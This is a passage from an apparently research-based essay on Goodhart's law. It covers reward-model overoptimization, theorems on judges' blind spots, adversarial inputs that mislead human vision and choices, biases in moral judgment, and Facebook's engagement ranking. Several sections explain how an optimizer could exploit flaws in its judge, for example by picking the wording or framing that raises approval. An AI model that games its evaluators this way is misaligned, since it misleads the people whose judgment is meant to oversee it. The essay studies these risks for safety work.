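An earlier experiment at OpenAI shows that light tails alone do not prevent harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimization increases, but collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. They instead used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as correct by definition. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

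The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-N, the curve closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to 8.2 for N = 10,000. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at four times the peak's KL divergence the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

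Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score a model could reach at a given distance from the original model. It only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Because the gold judge could not be wrong, the experiment measured only the errors a reward model makes in imitating a judge. Gao and colleagues listed this as its main limitation. They noted that human labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and gave OpenAI's robot hand as an example. By analogy, the gold judge can stand for a person's considered verdict and the smaller model for that person's quick one. Optimizing for the quick verdict could then make answers better and later worse by the considered one, but the experiment doesn't show what shape the human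 curve would have.

### When error and value are linked

Gao and colleagues found a decline, but Kwa and colleagues found light tails in similar models. Light-tailed error should not cause a decline if it is independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent. The answers that a reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad.

They describe a judge who is exactly right about any proposal worth more than 1 or less than −1. On the middling proposals in between, the judge adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. These errors are light-tailed and do not favour any level of quality. But a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a middling proposal with a large positive error than from a proposal really worth 8. However high a score the optimizer requires, the proposals it selects are worth no more than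 about 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence between true value and error more generally. If the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than error, expected true value keeps rising linearly with the score, whatever their correlation. They call this benign. Among the very top scorers, the score no longer distinguishes better options from worse ones, but the group as a whole keeps improving. Joint normality implies that the relationship between true value and error is the same at the extremes as among ordinary options, which is not true when there is a blind spot.

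The second case is much worse. True value is light-tailed with a minimum of 0, error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options. As the score rises, the expected true value falls towards 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², raising the required score tenfold cuts the expected true value about a hundredfold. If the chance falls as 1/x³, the cut is about a thousandfold. So which options the judge overrates matters more here than how heavy the tail is. Armstrong's siren worlds belong to this case, since the judge's largest error is about the worst outcome.

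### Harms that the judge does not notice

The discussion so far has assumed a judge who is right about nearly everything and badly wrong about a few cases. A judge can also miss the same thing every time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with an optimizer whose score counts only some of the things people value.

Their example is a content-recommendation system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below 0. The designers tell the optimizer to raise only revenue and engagement. The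 total rises at first, and if the optimizer reaches 5 on all four attributes, the total is 20, the highest possible. But because diversity and wellbeing are not part of its objective, the optimizer continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this pattern is general in their model. If the optimizer converges, every attribute missing from its score will be at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could reduce that attribute further to get more of something the score includes. They also gave a condition under which the total loss can be arbitrarily large, provided the missing attributes can decrease far enough.

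Here the search makes one small trade after another, and the judge approves each because the loss falls on something the judge does not see. The search does not have to find a rare case or a trap. For an agency guided by its survey, the ill health that widows near Calcutta did not report would be a missing attribute. The interests of anyone the judge does not consider would also be missing attributes.

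Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition for unlimited loss does not guarantee that a real optimizer will make things worse, because the attributes missing from its objective may have little room to decrease. Suppose happiness and beauty both matter, and resources limit them so that 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. An optimizer that cares only about happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that began with 2 of each. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and optimization can do harm on those views too.

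The model also assumes that everything valuable eventually competes for the same resources. In practice, many good things tend to come together, and a weak optimizer may be unable to raise one without raising the others. A stronger optimizer has more ways to raise one alone. So a score that leaves something out may be harmless for years and become harmful when the optimizer improves, even with the same score and the same judge.

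### How little has to be wrong

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely an AI's values must match human values before a perfect optimizer is safe. In its railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The AI agrees with people on three of the four outcomes but values the crash at 1, so a perfect optimizer with its values will crash the trains.

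Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and the AI could agree with people about 1,023 of them and still choose the worst. Cross and colleagues proved that if people regard no outcome as perfect, any test that tolerates even one disagreement can let through an AI that would bring about the worst outcome. In a continuous world, however strict the test is, some set of values passes it and still leads to the worst outcome. Those values match human values everywhere except for a very thin spike at the point people value least.

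An AI's objective can also include everything people care about but weigh it differently. In another of their examples, the objective of a restaurant's AI includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If meals have enough weight, the AI buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely. A human judge could likewise notice every consideration in a moral case and still judge it wrongly by giving one of them too little weight.

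These are worst-case results. Cross and colleagues proved that dangerous values can pass the tests, but they did not estimate how often training would produce such values. They call the spike in their proof unnatural and expect that an AI that passed a strict test would most naturally be well aligned. Calculating a probability of disaster would require an assumption about which values training tends to produce, which they do not make. They still think the risk justifies work on designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best options instead of taking the single best one.

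In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an AI that pursues a fixed score based only on outcomes. In their model, nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than the present, but reaching them takes skill. For example, a robot that moves at random falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. They prove that, under these conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer tends to produce a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value.

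Human feedback can supply only a limited amount of this information. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, so the 900 comparisons that taught a robot in a simple simulator to do a backflip conveyed at most 900 bits about what people wanted. Whether any realistic amount of feedback would be enough for an AI acting in the whole world depends on how well the model's assumptions describe that world, which a proof cannot establish.

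### What the mathematics leaves open

An optimizer can exploit a blind spot only if its search reaches it. Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the model writes. If a model would write a certain persuasive but wrong moral argument once in a billion answers, a search through 10,000 answers has about one chance in 100,000 of including it. Training can reach that argument faster, because it makes each partly successful answer more likely and then builds on it. Justin Gilmer's experiment with two spheres showed that a directed search can find errors far more effectively than random testing. But the directed search by Kwa and colleagues found no enormous scores in the reward model they attacked, so how easily a search finds errors also depends on the judge.

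It is also hard to know when to stop optimizing. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They also think harm from strong optimization is plausibly the default, since the conditions for a better result are narrow. The theorems do not establish that harm is the default, because they also describe judges for whom no breaking point exists. But the worked example supports the practical concern, because a developer who had seen only ordinary proposals could not tell that trouble starts after N = 500.

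If the best proposals usually get 3 or 4, the developer might notice a score of 10 and look into it. A less extreme blind spot would be harder to catch. If the judge gave the proposals in its blind spot a 4.5, one of them would still win about 61 per cent of the time at N = 10,000, and it would look like an unusually good idea.

Only measurement can establish how heavy the tails of human moral error are. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models, not people, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the question of how common heavy tails are in real applications to future work. Measuring them in moral judgment would take a lot of work. To be 95 per cent confident that a judge errs in fewer than one case in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 judgments in a row without a mistake, and an accepted standard for what counts as a mistake. They would also have to draw the cases from those an optimizer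 might search, which may be nothing like the cases people normally judge.

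## Do human judgments fail on unfamiliar or designed inputs?

Researchers have used computers to search for inputs that mislead people's eyes or steer their choices, and several of these searches succeeded. Nobody appears to have published a similar search for inputs that mislead people's moral judgment, even in 2025 or 2026. The evidence on moral judgment comes from cases that psychologists and philosophers wrote by hand. Those cases reveal errors, but they can't show how many more a computer search would find.

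### Exaggerated signals in animals

Animal experiments gave early examples of responses that work in ordinary life but fail on designed inputs. Tinbergen (1948) reviewed experiments on what triggers instinctive behaviour in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. He concluded that animals respond to a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignore the rest. Male sticklebacks defending a territory attacked crude fish models with red undersides much more than lifelike models without red. Robins attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

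This shortcut works well in a wood where red breast feathers nearly always belong to a rival robin. But an animal that reacts to one feature may react even more strongly to an exaggerated version of it, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, and they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of a parent's head. Some songbirds that lay pale blue eggs preferred a dummy egg that was bright blue with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* mentions another classic result, in which birds chose to sit on a gigantic cube.

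The effect is less dependable than these stories suggest. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that in Tinbergen's original gull data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. In another standard example, a cuckoo chick's begging calls resemble those of a whole brood and lead reed warblers to bring it more food. But a signal that works on one species may fail on another. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that when researchers played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, the swallows did not bring more food, and the males brought less.

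### Images evolved against a brain

In the bird experiments, people guessed which feature to exaggerate. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues automated the guessing in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019). They recorded from neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. An image generator produced 40 pictures, which were grey textures at first, and a computer ranked them by how strongly the neuron fired. It kept the best ten and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes behind the earlier pictures. This continued for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

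The neurons' response to the evolving pictures changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, almost always increasing. In 24 of them, the best evolved picture produced a significantly stronger response than the best natural picture shown alongside it, while a natural picture clearly produced the stronger response in only one. Some evolved pictures looked like faces or bodies, and others resembled nothing in particular. The search used no knowledge of how the brain is wired. It needed only a score for each picture and fewer than 10,000 attempts, with each round building on the last.

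Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, ran the search on a model of the monkey's brain instead of on the monkey. On the first day they recorded the responses of about ten sites in the same region to ordinary photographs. Overnight they fitted an artificial network to those responses and used it to design small changes to new photographs. The next day they showed the monkey the altered photographs. The changes were almost invisible to a person, yet one site that had produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for the unaltered photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. Neighbouring sites changed much less. The model generally overestimated the effects, but it was good at predicting which kinds of change would work best.

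These experiments show that a search can push activity in part of a brain outside its normal range, but they don't show that the animal misjudged anything or came to believe anything false.

### Pictures that mislead people

Adversarial examples attracted attention because they fooled machines but seemed not to affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, reasoning that a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool a person too. Participants saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

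Participants made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals or on a control set, in which the researchers had turned the same alterations upside down before adding them. The control pictures were just as degraded, so poor image quality alone could not explain the extra errors. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. When shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example, they leaned towards "dog" over "cat".

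The effects were small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who included several of the same researchers, put the increase in errors over the control pictures at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then ran experiments without a time limit, each with nearly 400 people. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They picked the copy altered towards "cat" 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Many of these questions had no right answer because the photograph often showed something else, so people had to go by faint impressions. Elsayed and colleagues found that viewers with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object.

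Even modest agreement between people and machines can be misleading. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people agreed only weakly with neural networks about adversarial images, and that much of this agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options.

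*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) later reported a much larger effect. The team took networks trained on adversarial examples to resist the usual attacks, then searched for somewhat larger changes to pictures that would still fool them. Viewers saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main experiments, about 90 per cent of their answers did not match the original animal. When the changes were designed to make the networks classify the picture as a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Results were much the same when viewers saw the pictures for 0.1 or 0.8 seconds.

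These pixel changes were small. They measured 30 on the team's scale, whereas two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people, so a researcher who had tried only random changes would have concluded that human vision is stable in this range.

It is less clear whether the viewers made a mistake. If someone alters a photograph of a dog so that most people see a cat, it may have become a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by treating an unhurried viewer's judgment as correct. By that standard, people misjudged the pictures in their study, but it is uncertain whether people misjudged the later ones.

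The method also depends on how closely the network resembles a person. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and showed 1,008 of them to 60 people. The viewers mostly agreed with one another, and the majority view of the other viewers predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time. But when the search had targeted a particular network, that network predicted people's answers no better than chance. A hard search against a model of human judgment may therefore find the model's errors and miss people's. This would make people harder to fool by this method, but it would also make the model a poor substitute for human judges.

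### Steering people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied decisions rather than perception. They trained a network to predict how people play simple games, trained an AI adversary to steer this simulated player, and then tested the adversary on real people.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiley face told them when they had won a reward. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It tended to place rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so many of those rewards went unseen. The 157 players chose the target 70 per cent of the time. In another game, players had to press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones. The adversary raised the average number of errors in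 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by rearranging when the rare shapes appeared.

The last game comes closest to morality because it involves trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could send any amount of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to give back. An AI partner trained to maximize its own earnings began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. When the researchers used the same method to train the AI to equalize earnings instead, it narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

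Trusting a generous partner is a sensible habit, but it fails against a partner designed to exploit it. However, the players were making choices for small sums, not moral judgments. The method also needed a good model of its target. An adversary trained on the simulated human player got that player to choose the target square 76 per cent of the time, compared with only 58 per cent for an adversary trained to steer a standard learning algorithm.

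### When intuition deserves trust

A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* took the experiments on altered pictures as a hint that human values may also have adversarial examples. Whether that guess is reasonable depends partly on how people acquire moral intuitions and what corrects them.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of experts such as fire commanders, set out to find where they disagreed. In their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet these conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. People can feel just as confident when the conditions are missing, so confidence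 is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

Everyday morality meets the two conditions reasonably well. A child who snatches a toy sees another child cry and hears from a parent within seconds. But a person who donates to a distant charity, or supports a policy that mostly affects people not yet born, rarely finds out what happened. Even if they do, the outcome alone doesn't show that their moral judgment was wrong. Most of the feedback people do get is other people's approval or anger, from which they learn what their community accepts. If the whole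 community shares a blind spot, this feedback will reinforce it, much as the physician's successes reinforced his confidence.

Joshua Greene used a similar idea in 2014 to argue against trusting automatic reactions to unfamiliar problems. He compared the moral mind to a camera, whose automatic settings for portraits and landscapes work well because the manufacturer anticipated those scenes. For other scenes, the photographer needs manual mode, which represents explicit reasoning.

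The philosopher Peter Railton, writing in the same journal issue, argued that the camera is a poor comparison. In his view, the brain systems behind emotional reactions keep learning from experience and can apply it to new situations, so an uneasy feeling about a strange plan may reflect knowledge that a person can't yet put into words. Greene's advice also faces the difficulty that explicit moral reasoning gets no better feedback on unfamiliar problems than intuition does, and a series of plausible steps can lead to a terrible conclusion. Unfamiliarity therefore seems a better reason to doubt any confident verdict than to always prefer the reasoned one.

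### Moral rules of thumb

In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people make moral errors when they take simple rules that usually work well and apply them to cases where the reasons behind the rules no longer hold.

One of Sunstein's examples comes from experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which people chose between two types of airbag. With the first, drivers in serious accidents had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a further one in 10,000 that the airbag itself would kill them. Most people preferred the first, even though the total risk with the second was only 1.01 per cent. Sunstein argued that people have a strong and usually sensible aversion to betrayal, and that they apply it to a device meant to protect them.

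Other scholars published replies alongside his article. Matthew Adler pointed out that people who don't judge acts only by their consequences may deny that Sunstein's examples are mistakes. Elizabeth Anderson attributed much of the problem to the setting. She argued that in real deliberation people treat moral rules as starting points and adjust them as they talk a problem through, which they can't do in a questionnaire. This is a good defence of human moral judgment, but it is less reassuring for an optimizer's designers, because a quick rating is much more like a questionnaire than a long discussion.

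Some errors in moral judgment are easier to establish because people themselves would call the deciding feature irrelevant. In experiments published in 2009, Greene and colleagues varied the footbridge case, in which killing a stranger will save five people from a trolley. About a third of participants approved when the bystander pushed the stranger by hand (31 per cent) or with a pole (33 per cent). About 60 per cent approved when the bystander threw a switch that dropped the stranger through a trapdoor, whether the switch was on the bridge or some distance away. In every version the same number of people died and the stranger's body stopped the trolley. A planner optimizing for approval could nearly double its approval rate by replacing the push with a trapdoor.

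People can also judge a harmful act less harshly when it is done through an intermediary. In another 2009 study, by Neeru Paharia and colleagues, participants read about a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sold the rights to a smaller company that raised it to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself. People who read both thought that selling the rights was worse. By the readers' own standard, those who saw only one version had a blind spot, and comparing the two versions was enough to reveal it.

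### Changing the wording or the order

The best-known framing experiment concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Kahneman offered participants a choice between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When they described the certain result as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they described the same result as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent did. In 2014 the Many Labs replication project, with more than 6,000 participants, confirmed the effect but found it about half as large.

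Even this effect may not be entirely an error. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would be a better outcome than "400 people will die". The effect disappeared in his experiments when he specified the exact numbers, but other researchers still found it after making similar changes.

Professional philosophers are also susceptible to such influences. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral cases in different orders to more than 300 philosophers, as well as to other academics and members of the public. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up published in 2015, the researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario and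 other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues were no less affected.

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood replied that order effects can be a sign of learning. Someone who considers the footbridge case first may notice that throwing the switch also kills a person, and so judge the switch case more strictly. People who see the cases in the other order may reach a different answer, and they can't all be right. But both groups may have reached their answers by learning from examples, as people do everywhere else.

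How many verdicts change matters more than whether the effect is statistically significant. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. In 2016 Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied that a statistically significant effect can leave most judgments unchanged. If 60 per cent of people approve under one wording and 40 per cent under another, only 20 per cent need to be sensitive to the wording to produce the difference. She reviewed the experiments and estimated that about 80 per cent of moral intuitions would stay the same when the framing changed. This method can undercount the changes, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel each other out.

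A later meta-analysis by McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), including Sinnott-Armstrong himself, gives her conclusion some support. It combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants in total, in which the wording stressed either the good or the bad side of the same outcome. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 would move approval from about 40 to 60 per cent, while one of 0.22 would move it from about 46 to 54 per cent, a net change in fewer than one verdict in ten.

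### Large numbers and single victims

People also respond weakly to the size of a harm, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues reported a survey in which they asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. But the researchers also told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, which may have made the differences look trivial. The economist Richard Carson later listed many surveys in which people offered more for larger benefits.

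The same thing can happen with human lives. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical programme would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The participants apparently cared about the share of the group saved as well as the number of people. A system optimizing for such judgments could win more approval by dividing a large population into small groups and describing a programme as rescuing most of one of them.

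The identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones, has held up less well. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley, covering 41 tests of the effect, found an average correlation of only 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the original study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations, so the effect could still exist when people give real money.

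### Which errors an optimizer could use

An optimizer can gain more from a small, consistent error in human judgment than from a large, random one, so even a wording with a modest effect can be useful if it shifts most people in the same direction. The direction is fairly predictable for wordings that stress lives saved, for harm done by machinery instead of by hand, and for benefits to a large share of a small group, but much less so for stories about a single victim.

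Selection can also make small average effects larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wording of a proposal changes its approval by a normally distributed amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of 1,000 wordings would then raise approval by about 13 points, enough to turn 40 per cent support into a majority. Finding it requires accurate measurements of each wording. If the optimizer tested each one on only 100 people, chance differences between the groups would be larger than the real effects, and the gain would fall to about 8 points. Even that would take 100,000 ratings. Using a model of the raters would be far cheaper, but the search might then exploit the model's errors, as in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues.

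The published experiments could overstate or understate how unreliable moral judgments are. Philosophers spent decades constructing trolley cases that set one intuition against another, so everyday moral verdicts are probably more stable than verdicts on those cases. But the experimenters usually varied only one or two features at a time, chosen from their own ideas about what might matter. An automated search could try thousands of combinations that nobody would think of. In vision, people had collected optical illusions for centuries, but Gaziv and colleagues needed a directed search to find small changes that altered most viewers' answers.

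Researchers could use Dezfouli and colleagues' method to search for failures in moral judgment. They would train a model on people's verdicts, search for cases that mislead the model, and then show those cases to people. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, collected some 40 million decisions that would be suitable training data. Deciding which of the resulting verdicts were errors would be harder. One option is to count only the verdicts that people take back after full disclosure and rewording.

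## What happened when social media feeds were optimized for engagement?

Social media companies have spent years searching for posts that people react to, and many of those reactions are moral, though the companies were not looking for moral errors. Each time someone opens a feed, a ranking system predicts how likely they are to like, share or reply to each available post, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The users are the judges, and the proxy is their engagement, meaning what they click, share, comment on or watch.

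High engagement can mean that a feed has captured people's attention, so they keep scrolling through posts they neither enjoy nor approve of. It can also mean that the feed has exploited a moral blind spot, leading people to condemn or despise someone they would judge differently if they were calmer or better informed. Engagement figures look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about what people believe, feel and say they want.

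### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would change how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), who headed the News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the aim was to make it "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

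Most public knowledge of what followed comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on such documents and reported that the company also had a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

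Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Nieman Lab (2021), reactions earned more points than likes because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression.

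CNN Business reports that Facebook put together the first version of the measure in just over a month at the end of 2017. According to an internal note, staff asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to choose the weights in that time. A spokeswoman replied that significant research had gone into the measure and that the company had tested several versions before launch. But the points recorded how much people interacted, not whether they were friendly to each other or glad to have seen the post.

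In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the results. A BuzzFeed post listing things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals struggled to get noticed, and Peretti said that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

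Political parties adapted too. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. By rewarding certain posts, the ranking system led people to write more of them, as well as selecting from what they had already written.

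Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and other events could explain some of the hostility. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* cites data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that angry reactions dominated many pages. The data fit the complaints but can't separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of the news at the time.

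Facebook's own data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. They also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The change also did some good. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, time on the site fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from favouring comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

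Staff proposed fixes, including a change to the part of the formula that raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. When Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health posts in 2020, less false content spread. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the reduction to other kinds of posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI to improve users' wellbeing, but was now unwilling to let it fall materially in order to improve what they saw.

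Facebook's ranking system once counted an angry emoji as four times as important as a like. Yet an employee noted that Zuckerberg had suggested the emoji at the time as a way to show dislike of a post. Facebook cut the emoji's weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

Someone who reacts to a cruel post with an angry face, or comments that it is wrong, may be judging it correctly. The error here was in the scoring formula, which counted that condemnation as a reason to show the post to more people.

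Facebook rejected the broader charge. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. According to a statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the change was meant to improve people's experience. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Stone's point is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook created political division, but it does not address the complaint that the formula rewarded hostile posts. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

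### Why outrage gets quick reactions

Moral outrage is anger at someone for breaking a moral rule, usually with a wish to see them blamed or punished. In *Moral Outrage in the Digital Age* (2017), the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that digital media make outrage easier to provoke and more rewarding to express. Most people rarely witness a serious wrong in person, but a feed can show them striking examples from all over the world. Confronting a wrongdoer in person takes effort and risks retaliation, while condemning one online takes seconds and brings visible approval from like-minded people. Crockett suggested that expressing outrage could become a habit, so that people do it without feeling much outrage, as a habitual snacker eats without being hungry.

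In 2017, William Brady and colleagues published an analysis of about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "greed", was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. At that rate, a tweet with three such words would get 73 per cent more retweets than a similar tweet with none. But Jason Burton and colleagues reported in 2021 that the pattern did not appear consistently in other collections of tweets. They also showed that the same kind of analysis could make a meaningless count of the letters X, Y and Z appear to influence retweets.

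*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. The odds that people would share a post were about 67 per cent higher for each word in it that referred to the other political side. These results are also correlational, and the researchers could not tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

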